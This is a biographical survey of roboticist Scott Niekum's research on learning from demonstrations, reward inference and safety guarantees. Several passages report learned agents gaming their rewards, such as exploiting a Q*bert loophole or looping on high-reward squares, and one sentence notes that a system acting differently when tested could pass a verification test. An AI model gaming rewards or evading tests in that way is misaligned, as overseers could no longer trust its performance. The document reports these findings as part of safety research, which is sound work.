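# Scott Niekum: career in robot learning and AI alignment

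## Education, doctorate and postdoctoral work, 2001 to 2015

Scott Niekum is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR). He studies how machines can use demonstrations and stated preferences to learn what people want, and how to bound the risk that they learn it wrongly. He began in robotics and moved over the following decade toward AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. The dates below come from his curriculum vitae.

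| Dates | Position | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Bachelor's student in computer science | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2009–2013 | Doctoral student under Andrew Barto | University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| 2013–2015 | Postdoctoral fellow with Christopher Atkeson | Carnegie Mellon University, Robotics Institute |
| 2015–2021 | Assistant professor | University of Texas at Austin |
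| 2021–2022 | Associate professor | University of Texas at Austin |
| 2022– | Associate professor | University of Massachusetts Amherst |

### Basic concepts

A robot arm learning to put a red block on top of a green one illustrates the ideas behind most of this work. In reinforcement learning, the arm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and so defines the arm's goal. It might assign 1 whenever the red block rests on the green one and 0 otherwise. The arm learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as closing the gripper when the red block is between its fingers.

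Writing a good reward function is harder than it looks. If the function rewards the arm for every second that the red block is higher than the green one, the arm can collect full reward by holding the red block in the air and never letting go. It would then be badly aligned with the person who wrote the function, even though it did very well at the task as written.

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is an alternative in which a person guides the arm through the stacking a few times and the robot learns from the recordings. The simplest version replays the movement, which fails if someone moves the green block. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. If the red block ends up on the green one wherever the two started, stacking is probably the goal, and the robot can search for its own way to do it.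 The inference is uncertain because the same recordings would also fit a person who only wanted the red block off the table.

### Carnegie Mellon and Andrew Barto

Niekum earned his first degree at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, with an additional major in cognitive science. According to Hodges (2017), in *New Faculty Profile*, he has known since he was 19 that he wanted to study artificial intelligence. On the hour-long bus ride to an internship, he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which deals in part with AI and how consciousness might emerge. His senior thesis, *Reliable Rock Detection and Classification for Autonomous Science* (2005), is about robotic exploration, where a rover out of easy contact with its operators has to identify interesting rocks by itself. He also co-wrote two conference papers on the subject that year, and Carnegie Mellon gave him its alumni award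 for undergraduate research. He received honorable mentions from the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship programme in 2009 and 2010.

In September 2009 he began his doctorate at Amherst under Andrew Barto. Starting in the late 1970s, Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton had laid much of the groundwork of modern reinforcement learning there, and their 1998 textbook became the field's standard introduction. They shared the 2024 Turing Award for this work, and Barto used the occasion to criticise companies that release AI without adequate safeguards. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Semantically Grounded Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations* (2013), Niekum credits Barto with guiding him closely at first and later giving him freedom, even when the research moved away from Barto's usual interests. Niekum's first project was well within those interests.

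### Evolved reward functions

Niekum wanted to know whether the obvious reward function for a task is also the best one to learn from. The way animals learn suggests that it may not be. Natural selection favours creatures that survive and reproduce, but no animal gets a signal each time its reproductive prospects improve. Instead, hunger, thirst and perhaps curiosity steer its learning toward things that bring benefits much later. Barto and two co-authors had already found, by brute-force search over a small set of candidates, that artificial learners can do better with a reward function other than the task's own score. Niekum set out to search a far larger space with Barto and Lee Spector of Hampshire College.

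*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) describes a test world called Hungry-Thirsty, a six-by-six grid with walls that form four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Drinking removes thirst for one time step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds a point to the agent's fitness, which is the task's own score.

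Each reward function is a small program that takes in facts about the agent's state and returns a number. PushGP, a system for evolving programs, evolves these reward functions over many generations. To score a candidate, it gives the program to an agent as its reward function, lets the agent learn by trial and error for a lifetime, and counts the fitness points, repeating this across different placements of food and water. A candidate scores well only if an agent that learns from it ends up eating more, so resembling the fitness score is no advantage in itself.

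A different reward function could help an agent learn faster. An agent rewarded only for eating must find the water, drink, reach the food before thirst returns and eat, all by luck, before it receives any reward. A reward function that also penalises thirst gives it feedback as soon as it drinks. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, observe that rewarding only the finished task makes exploration much longer and is impractical beyond toy problems. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, argue more generally that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

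With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward function beat the best one from the brute-force search, which was limited to a coarse list of numbers. Adding the agent's position as an input slowed the search until about the tenth generation and then gave a slightly better result. Niekum also added up to four useless inputs, random integers between 0 and 4, which slowed progress relatively little. The journal version, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), reported a statistically significant but slight improvement when the world stayed the same, and a larger one when the world changed during the agent's life or when that life was short. This fits the explanation, since a head start helps most when an agent has little time to learn.

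A substitute reward can also fail badly, even when it looks sensible. In another grid world, Barto and Dabney, a student in the same laboratory, rewarded an agent according to each position's true value for reaching a goal. The agent found a loop of high-reward squares and followed it instead of going to the goal, and it did no better than an agent whose rewards were random penalties. Niekum returned to faulty reward functions more than a decade later, in studies of how people write them.

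### The dissertation: from demonstrations to a task model

By 2012 Niekum was working mainly on teaching robots. In *Complex Task Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations*, an outline of his thesis plans from that year, he argued that robots would be used outside the laboratory only if ordinary users could program them. Experts could already make a robot fold laundry or bake cookies, but each task took a great deal of hand-written code that was of little use for the next one. Learning from demonstration offered an alternative, but most methods either learned one policy for a whole task, which failed on long tasks, or required the teacher to divide the task into pieces beforehand. Niekum wanted software that could find the pieces itself after the teacher performed the task from start to finish.

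Two alumni of Barto's laboratory helped Niekum with this work. George Konidaris, a senior member when Niekum arrived, advised him throughout the programme and kept working with him after leaving for MIT. Sarah Osentoski, by then at the engineering company Bosch, provided much of his funding and access to robots. Niekum did a good part of the work during a six-month internship at Willow Garage, the company that made the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels.

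*Learning Grounded Finite-State Representations from Unstructured Demonstrations*, a 2015 journal article by Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method. The teacher first moves the PR2's arms through the task by hand, while the robot records the position and opening of its grippers ten times a second. The robot also records the positions of the objects, using visual tags attached to them.

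The software then cuts the recordings into skills, using a statistical model from Emily Fox and colleagues with the forbidding name of beta process autoregressive hidden Markov model. The model assumes that at every moment $t$ the movement follows one of several hidden modes, $z_t$, and that each mode is a simple rule for getting from one position to the next:

$$y_t = A_{z_t}\, y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded position, $A_{z_t}$ is a matrix belonging to the mode, and $e_t$ is noise. A skill is a period during which one mode stays active. Because the rule describes changes in position rather than the positions themselves, two reaching movements toward different places can count as the same skill. Unlike an ordinary hidden Markov model, which requires the number of modes in advance, this model infers the number. It also keeps a common library of modes, from which each demonstration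 may use a different subset.

Next, the software works out which object each skill refers to. It plots the end point of every segment once relative to each object and once relative to the robot's torso. If the end points of several segments cluster together when plotted relative to the red block, those segments are probably movements to the red block. When a segment falls into clusters in more than one plot, the software uses the largest cluster.

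To perform a skill in a new arrangement, the robot turns the recorded segment into a dynamic movement primitive, an equation of motion that behaves like a spring with a damper:

$$\tau \dot v = K(g-x) - Dv - K(g-x_0)s + K f(s)$$

The spring, of strength $K$, pulls the hand from its position $x$ toward the goal $g$, and the damping term $Dv$ keeps it from overshooting. The function $f$, which the software fits to the demonstration, adds the shape of the teacher's movement. The variable $s$ starts at 1 and decays toward 0, so the effect of $f$ fades and the hand settles at the goal. The term with the starting point $x_0$ cancels the spring's pull at the start, which prevents a jerk, and $\tau$ sets the speed. If someone has moved the green block, the robot shifts $g$ by the same amount, and the equation adjusts the rest of the movement.

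Niekum and his co-authors first tried this in simulation, on the red and green blocks. After five demonstrations, the simulated PR2 carried the red block to the green one in all five new arrangements. In one, the red block then fell off because part of the green block was outside the camera's view and the robot misjudged where the green block's center was. Niekum and his co-authors count this trial as a success given what the robot could see, although a user would have counted it as a failure.

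In a test on a real PR2, the robot had to fill in a survey on a whiteboard by picking up a marker and drawing an X in the box for "robot", not those for "male" or "female". The teacher demonstrated this six times and lifting the marker overhead once. The robot then completed the survey in three new arrangements. The model identified the overhead lift as a separate skill in all 50 runs, from a single example. It gave reaching and drawing the same label because the two movements were statistically similar, and only the object-finding step distinguished them. In three of the recordings, it also found a small extra skill that seems to have been the robot's shoulder twitching when the teacher first touched the arm.

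In this first version, published in 2012, the robot picked the most similar demonstration and replayed its skills in order without checking whether they had worked. *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration* (2013), by Niekum, Chitta and colleagues, addressed this weakness by replacing the fixed order with a finite-state model of the task. In this diagram, each node is a skill, and each arrow leads from one skill to another that followed it in some demonstration. Where several arrows leave a node, the robot compares the current positions of its hands and the objects with those in the recordings, and chooses the skill that came next in the closest match.

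If built naively, such a diagram groups similar movements in one node even when they serve different purposes. For example, a small twist of the wrist during a grasp looks much like the twisting that drives in a screw. The software therefore splits a node in two if segments with different predecessors refer to different objects, lead to different next skills, or have clearly different lengths.

In the last step, when the robot makes a mistake, the teacher presses a button, takes hold of the arms and completes the task by hand. The software adds this correction to the earlier recordings and rebuilds everything from scratch, so the diagram gains a branch for the mistake and how to recover from it.

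Niekum and his colleagues tested whether the robot could screw one leg into a small IKEA table after eight demonstrations. The robot sometimes missed its grasp when the leg lay at an awkward angle and could not reach the leg when it was too far away, so the teacher added one correction for each problem. The researchers then compared four versions over ten trials each. The robot failed all ten when it could choose any skill at any time, often because it repeated one skill forever. It also failed all ten when it used the diagram without splitting. It succeeded seven times with splitting, and nine times with splitting and the two corrections.

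During each trial, an operator could help by nudging an object or a gripper up to five centimetres. The nine successes took an average of 1.3 nudges, and only one of the ten trials succeeded without help. Six of the ten trials also reproduced the kinds of trouble that the corrections had covered, so the result is little evidence of how well the robot could recover from problems nobody had anticipated. The remaining errors were small misjudgements while inserting the screw. More corrections did not help with these, because they seemed random and gave the robot nothing to learn from. The comparison is convincing evidence for the value of the splitting, which raised the number of successes from zero to seven with the same demonstrations.

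Another experiment failed. The teacher showed the PR2 how to put a peg in a hole, and in some demonstrations missed several times before getting it in. Niekum and colleagues hoped the diagram would gain a loop for retrying, but the model grouped all the attempts into one long movement. They suggest that the problem may be fundamental, because their model groups movements by statistical similarity, while a retry makes sense only in terms of the teacher's goal. They leave a solution to later work. They also propose inferring a reward function for each skill by inverse reinforcement learning, but for a different purpose, to let the robot improve its skills through practice. Niekum's research later turned to inferring reward functions.

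Roboticists now mostly use other methods to teach robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, both from 2025, are large neural networks that learn from demonstrations of many different tasks and turn camera images and a natural-language instruction into movements.

### Carnegie Mellon again: detecting a change in how things move

Niekum defended his thesis in August 2013 and returned to Pittsburgh as a postdoctoral fellow with Christopher Atkeson at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. There he began studying a different use of demonstrations, in which a robot might watch a person handle an object to learn how the object works rather than what to do.

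*Online Bayesian Changepoint Detection for Articulated Motion Models* (2015), by Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, presented CHAMP ("changepoint detection using approximate model parameters"), a method for detecting when the joint between two parts starts to behave differently. The arm of a stapler, for example, swings freely until someone pushes it past a certain point, and then it locks. Existing software could identify from video whether two parts were joined by a hinge or a slider, but it did not allow for such changes.

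CHAMP considers three ways in which two parts can be joined: rigidly, by a slider or by a hinge. As observations come in, it keeps a set of hypotheses about when the last change happened and which kind of joint has held since then, and it scores each by how well that joint explains the movement. The difficulty is that the more flexible joints can always fit better. A hinge has nine adjustable numbers in this scheme and a rigid connection has six, so a hinge that hardly turns will imitate a rigid connection and fit the noise a little more closely besides. An earlier method by Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu deals with this by averaging over every possible setting of the numbers, which is often too hard to compute. CHAMP takes only the best-fitting setting $\hat\theta$ and subtracts a penalty:

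$$\ln L \approx \ln p(y \mid q, \hat\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2} k_q \ln n$$

In this formula, $y$ stands for the observations since the supposed change, $n$ for their number, $q$ for the kind of joint and $k_q$ for its number of adjustable values. After ten seconds of video, or 100 observations, CHAMP prefers a hinge to a rigid connection only if the hinge makes the data 1,000 times more probable. The method also assumes a typical length for each stretch of movement, which makes it less likely to detect a change at every wobble. Finally, it selects the best-scoring sequence of changes.

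On artificial data with four known changes, CHAMP found the right number in all 100 runs and placed each change within two time steps of the truth. The technical report *CHAMP* (2014), by Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, gives the same result for a second artificial data set. The trials with real objects were demonstrations of the idea, with one recording each and tags on the two parts. For the stapler, CHAMP found a hinge followed by a rigid connection, and the range of angles at which the lock engages. When a person turned a whiteboard eraser in the hand by pushing it against a table, the axis of rotation was enough to work out where the fingers had been. For the IKEA table, CHAMP found that the leg was rigid only in the plane of the tabletop after insertion, and in every direction once screwed in. A robot could use this difference to check whether it had finished the job, though no robot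 acted on any of these results in the experiments.

CHAMP had no model of a screw, so it described the turning leg as three successive hinges, each with a lower centre than the last. It would also report a slider between two unconnected objects that happened to move along a straight line relative to each other. Observation alone cannot show whether the objects are connected, so Niekum and colleagues proposed that the robot track its uncertainty and move the objects itself to find out.

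## The University of Texas at Austin and the turn to safety guarantees, 2015 to 2022

In August 2015 Niekum became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directed the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL). According to UTCS Artificial Intelligence's *The Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL)*, the lab's goal was to get personal robots into homes and workplaces with minimal help from robotics experts. This continued the aim of his thesis. He told Hodges (2018), in *Professor Scott Niekum Teaches Robots to Help Humans with Dreaded Tasks*, that programming a single task by hand still took an expert weeks or months. Furniture assembly remained a favourite test. According to The Texas Scientist's *How to Train Your Robot*, the team would know that its teaching interface was solid if a robot could learn to assemble IKEA furniture, which takes dexterity, planning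 and spatial awareness.

Much of the lab's work dealt with the practical side of teaching robots. In *Scalable Robot Autonomy through Remote Operator Assistance and Lifelong Learning*, Niekum, Thomaz and colleagues imagined a robot that sets out and clears a hotel breakfast. It would have to notice whether a pancake was burnt or stuck to the pan, and contact a call centre if it could not find a new plan. For the same project, Niekum and his student Yuchen Cui developed a method in which the robot proposes the path it expects to learn most from, and a person marks which parts of it are good and bad.

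Niekum had been studying whether robots could learn tasks. Judging by the titles in his curriculum vitae, between 2016 and 2018 he gradually began to study how sure anyone could be that a robot had learned the right thing as well. A grant from 2012 was for "Multiple Task Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations", while one that began in August 2016 was for "High Confidence, Efficient Learning Under Rich Task Specifications". In October 2016 he was still lecturing on discovering structure in robotics tasks, but between November 2018 and January 2021 he gave a talk called "Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics" eleven times. By 2021 his titles mentioned value alignment. The website of the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab illustrates the new aim with a robot that keeps getting better at clearing the dinner table, with a guarantee that collisions and spills are very unlikely.

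### Performance bounds for inverse reinforcement learning

Daniel Brown, Niekum's doctoral student from 2016 to 2020, led most of the work on guarantees for robots that learn from people. Suppose a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how much worse, at most, the robot's policy could be than the best possible one. But that difference depends on the demonstrator's reward function, which the robot never observes, and many reward functions fit the same demonstrations.

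Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the policy under many of these reward functions at once. They used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique that draws reward functions at random, favouring those that explain the demonstrations well. It assumes that in situation $s$ the demonstrator chooses action $a$ with probability

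$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{c\,Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward, under the reward function $R$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The number $c$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be, from choosing actions at random when $c=0$ to picking the best action more consistently as $c$ grows.

For each sampled reward function, the software computes the loss, which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the robot's policy. It then sorts the losses and reports a high quantile. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 95th percentile. To allow for sampling error, the method reports the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that the true percentile is no higher. Doubling every reward would double every loss, so Brown and Niekum also fix the overall size of the reward weights.

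They tested the method on 200 random nine-by-nine grids, where an agent had to infer the cost of different terrains. The bound on the 95th percentile exceeded the true loss 98% of the time. It averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An earlier bound by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The comparison is a little uneven, because the earlier bound allows for every possible reward function, however implausible, while the new one relies on a model of how the demonstrator chooses.

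In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies. One avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked them correctly. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator were in each lane or in a collision, ranked the safe policy last. Collisions took up little of the driving time, so the safe policy's preference for the right lane counted as a bigger difference.

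The method's main weakness was the choice of $c$. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and the software used $c=50$, the bounds were often lower than the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but Brown and Niekum left the choice of $c$ for a particular demonstrator to later work. A hospital that trusted its demonstrators too much could therefore underestimate the loss. The method was also slow, since the software had to solve the whole task again for every reward function it sampled. This was feasible for a small grid but not for a video game.

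### T-REX: learning from ranked demonstrations

Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator seem nearly perfect, so a robot that learns from a poor demonstrator performs poorly too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which instead uses several demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward function that explains the ranking. If that function reflects what makes one demonstration better than another, it may also give a higher reward to an attempt that is better than all of them.

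A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each situation, and the rewards along a demonstration $\tau$ are added up. The probability that a person prefers demonstration $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ is then

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}$$

If the rewards add up to 2 for the first demonstration and 3 for the second, the second is preferred with probability $e^3/(e^2+e^3) \approx 20.1/27.5 \approx 0.73$. Only the difference matters, so sums of 102 and 103 give the same probability, and equal sums give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to make the actual rankings as probable as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy to maximize this reward.

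The formula is a preference model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already used it in 2017 to train agents on Atari games, but they needed people to provide thousands of comparisons during training, while T-REX needed only a ranking made beforehand. The formula later became standard in RLHF, the training of language models on human comparisons, and Niekum later questioned it at Amherst.

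Brown and his co-authors tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations (66 pairs) per game. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the researchers hid the score from the network. In one version, they ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In another, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of videos and chose the better player, with six votes per pair.

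| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

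T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with true rankings and in five with human rankings. These results somewhat overstate its typical performance, because each score is the best of three training runs. In Enduro, a racing game, the workers' rankings were little more accurate than chance, and the agent scored almost nothing. Yet T-REX did well in Beam Rider with rankings that were only slightly more accurate, so it is hard to predict how many errors are too many. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated wrong rankings for up to about 15% of pairs.

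T-REX could also learn a misleading reward from correct rankings. In Pong, the network rewarded long games with no clear winner, so the agent still lost, though by less than the demonstrators. In Q*bert, the agent scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The learned rewards matched the true scores poorly in that game, so the agent's huge score is weak evidence that T-REX had found the right reward function. T-REX also failed at games that involve mazes and several goals at once. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best of its novice human demonstrators had scored 2,600.

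### D-REX: rankings without a person

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and some recordings come with no ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates the rankings automatically. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones. For Atari, the researchers used random actions 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time and recorded 20 games at each level. D-REX ranks games with less noise above those with more and passes the ranked games to T-REX. Anything that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, while whatever stays equally common probably does not matter.

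Brown and his co-authors also argued on theoretical grounds that rankings help because each comparison rules out some possible reward functions. If the comparisons were random, each would on average halve the possibilities, and seven would eliminate about 99% of them. Comparisons made by adding noise are not random in this sense, so the calculation shows only how informative rankings could be.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. In Breakout it scored 95 to the demonstration's 59, and with a simulated two-legged runner it scored 973 to 188. In Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 to the demonstration's 14. To check that D-REX had not just learned to reward survival, the researchers trained another agent that earned one point for every time step. D-REX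 did better than that agent in every Atari game except Pong. The method depends on the demonstrator being clearly better than random, because otherwise adding noise would not produce a meaningful ranking.

### Bayesian REX: putting a bound on the learned reward

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function, with no indication of how wrong it might be. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, reused the sampling from the 2018 bounds and made it fast enough for Atari. Their method, Bayesian REX, scores each candidate reward function with the pairwise formula, which avoids solving the game for every candidate. It also trains most of the neural network once and then freezes it. The frozen part turns each screen into 64 numbers, or features, and a reward function is a list of 64 weights for them. With 66 comparisons,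 an ordinary laptop drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes, whereas the older method needed more than ten hours of training for one.

To evaluate a policy, the software calculates the average total of each feature when the policy plays, then multiplies these totals by each sampled list of weights. The 5th percentile of the resulting predicted rewards serves as the lower bound. The researchers tested this on a Beam Rider policy that did nothing. The game ran for 99,994 steps until the emulator stopped it. Because longer games tended to score higher in the demonstrations, the policy's average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best policy that played. But its lower bound was much worse, at −1,557 compared with 31.5.

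The bound failed in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball, and so never scored, had a lower bound of 1.0, above the 0.5 of a weak policy that did play. A policy that scored 401 had the lowest bound, −370. Brown and his co-authors suggest that this was because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so none showed what happens when the ball reaches the upper bricks. When they added one game from each of the two policies to the ranking, the bounds became 289 for the high-scoring policy and −13.5 for the one that never released the ball. This easy fix required someone to look at the policies that the bound was supposed to evaluate. The predicted rewards are also on an arbitrary scale, so they can rank policies but cannot give a lower bound in game points.

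### Value alignment verification

Brown then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and kept working with Niekum. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2021, proposed a kind of driving test for robots. They count a policy $\pi'$ as aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, in every situation $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon$$

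where $V^*_R$ is the most reward that any policy could expect under the person's reward function $R$, and $V^{\pi'}_R$ is what the robot's policy would get. The aim is to establish this with as few questions as possible, and without working out the robot's whole reward function.

They proved that a short test is possible if the robot acts perfectly according to its own reward function, and if that function and the person's are both weighted sums of the same features. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one sets a condition on the robot's weights, and many of the conditions are redundant. In a small island world, for example, reaching the goal added 50 points, each step on land subtracted 1, and each step in water subtracted 50. Two questions were enough: whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering on land, and whether it preferred land to water.

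If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take, no such proof is possible, because the robot might act differently the next time. People also usually cannot write down their reward function. For this case, the researchers built tests from a person's preferences between pairs of simulated drives. With a simulated person whose reward function was known, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. The theory also assumes that the robot uses the same reward function to answer questions and to act, so a system that behaved differently when tested could pass.

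Research on the question continued after these tests. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, credits Brown and his co-authors with formally introducing the problem. Niekum returned to work on guarantees at Amherst, this time for language models.

### Off-policy evaluation and shielding

From 2017, Niekum worked with Peter Stone, a fellow professor at Austin, and Stone's student Josiah Hanna on off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to judge another. A hospital, for example, could use records from its old treatment rule to estimate how a new one would perform, without the risk of trying it on patients. Most methods estimated only the average result, which can hide a small chance of disaster.

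Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimated the whole range of results. Four of the six authors were at Amherst, including Yash Chandak and Philip Thomas. Their method gives each recorded case a weight $\rho_i$, which is the probability of its sequence of actions under the new policy divided by that under the old. If the old rule chose a treatment half the time and the new one would choose it 80% of the time, one such choice gives a weight of 1.6. The estimated probability that the new policy's result $G$ is at most $\nu$ is then

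$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,G_i \le \nu} \rho_i$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded cases, and the sum includes only those whose result $G_i$ was at most $\nu$. Chandak and his co-authors put a confidence band around this curve. To get a lower bound on the average, they find the most pessimistic curve that fits inside the band, and they do the same for the median or the average of the worst cases. Because every bound comes from one band, they all hold together with, say, 95% probability.

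The researchers tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommender system and a grid world. Its bounds on the average were about as good as those from a method designed only for averages, and its bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that a specialised method needed. Bounds on the worst cases needed more data than bounds on the median. When users' interests drifted over time, the basic version gave misleading bounds. A version that modelled the drift was more accurate, but its guarantee was only approximate.

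Long sequences are the main difficulty because the weights multiply. Ten choices with a weight of 1.6 each have a combined weight of about 110, so a few unusual records can dominate the estimate. The method also requires the old policy's exact action probabilities, which a computer system can log but a doctor cannot easily supply. If the old policy never tried an action, its records cannot be used to estimate how that action would turn out.

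*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which Niekum wrote with Ufuk Topcu and others, takes a more direct approach and blocks dangerous actions while the agent learns. A shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or checks the agent's choices and replaces any unsafe one. Designers need a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment to build the shield. Later researchers have extended the idea to several agents and to environments with unknown dynamics, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites many of these variants. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software writes the model of a small test world automatically.

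### Students, collaborators and awards

Seven doctoral students had finished under Niekum at Austin by the end of 2022, three of them with a second adviser.

| Graduate | Year | Subject of thesis | Co-adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Brown | 2020 | Safe and efficient inverse reinforcement learning | |
| Ajinkya Jain | 2021 | How objects move, and robot planning under uncertainty | |
| Akanksha Saran | 2021 | Using human cues in learning from demonstration | Andrea Thomaz |
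| Yuchen Cui | 2021 | Teaching robots with little effort | |
| Prasoon Goyal | 2022 | Using language to specify tasks | Raymond Mooney |
| Wonjoon Goo | 2022 | Imitation learning from imperfect data | |
| Mincheol Kim | 2022 | Dexterous manipulation | Ashish Deshpande |

Only Brown's thesis has safety in its title. The other theses suggest that the lab kept working on how to teach robots, even as Niekum's own talks focused increasingly on safety guarantees. For example, Saran and Thomaz studied what a teacher's gaze reveals, and Goyal and Mooney turned written instructions into rewards.

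In March 2018, Texas Computer Science announced that Niekum had received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for promising early-career faculty. It provided $524,605 over five years for "Safe and Efficient Robot Learning from Demonstration in the Real World". In October 2019 the department announced a Young Investigator Award from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, worth $450,000 over three years, for teaching robots with additional contextual data. His college also gave him its teaching excellence award that year. His largest grant as lead investigator was $1,594,000 from the Army Futures Command, for research on how people and AI can search together. In 2022 "Universal Off-Policy Evaluation" won the best paper award at RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. Niekum moved back to Amherst that September.

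## Return to UMass Amherst and research on human preferences, from 2022

UMass Amherst's *CICS announces five new faculty hires 2022* (2022) introduced Niekum as a specialist in machine learning and robotics. His lab there, SCALAR, has since moved toward language models. In November 2025, his UMass Amherst home page still said he wanted robots and other learning agents to work in the real world with minimal help from experts, nearly the same goal as his Austin lab's. By October 2026, he had rewritten the page to say that the goal was to ensure that AI systems are well aligned with human objectives and safe to deploy, "from large language models to robotics". The lab's papers expand its name as "Safe, Correct, and Aligned" instead of "Safe, Confident, and Aligned".

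In 2024 Niekum listed five current doctoral students. Sylee Dandekar and Yaswanth Chittepu had joined him at Amherst in autumn 2023, while Caleb Chuck, Harshit Sikchi and Christina Yuan had started at Austin. He also held an adjunct post at UT Austin as of March 2025, according to the university's *Scott Niekum*. Chittepu later led most of the work on language models described below. Ativ Joshi and Rajarshi Bhattacharjee, also at Amherst, wrote papers with Chittepu and Niekum in 2026.

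The lab's funding has changed along with its subject. Much of Niekum's funding in Austin came from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) instead acknowledges the National Science Foundation, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Center for AI Safety is the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. By 2026 the lab also had support from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

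Niekum is also an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics, a part-time post for academics. A gift from Amazon paid for the research in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which the team did at the university.

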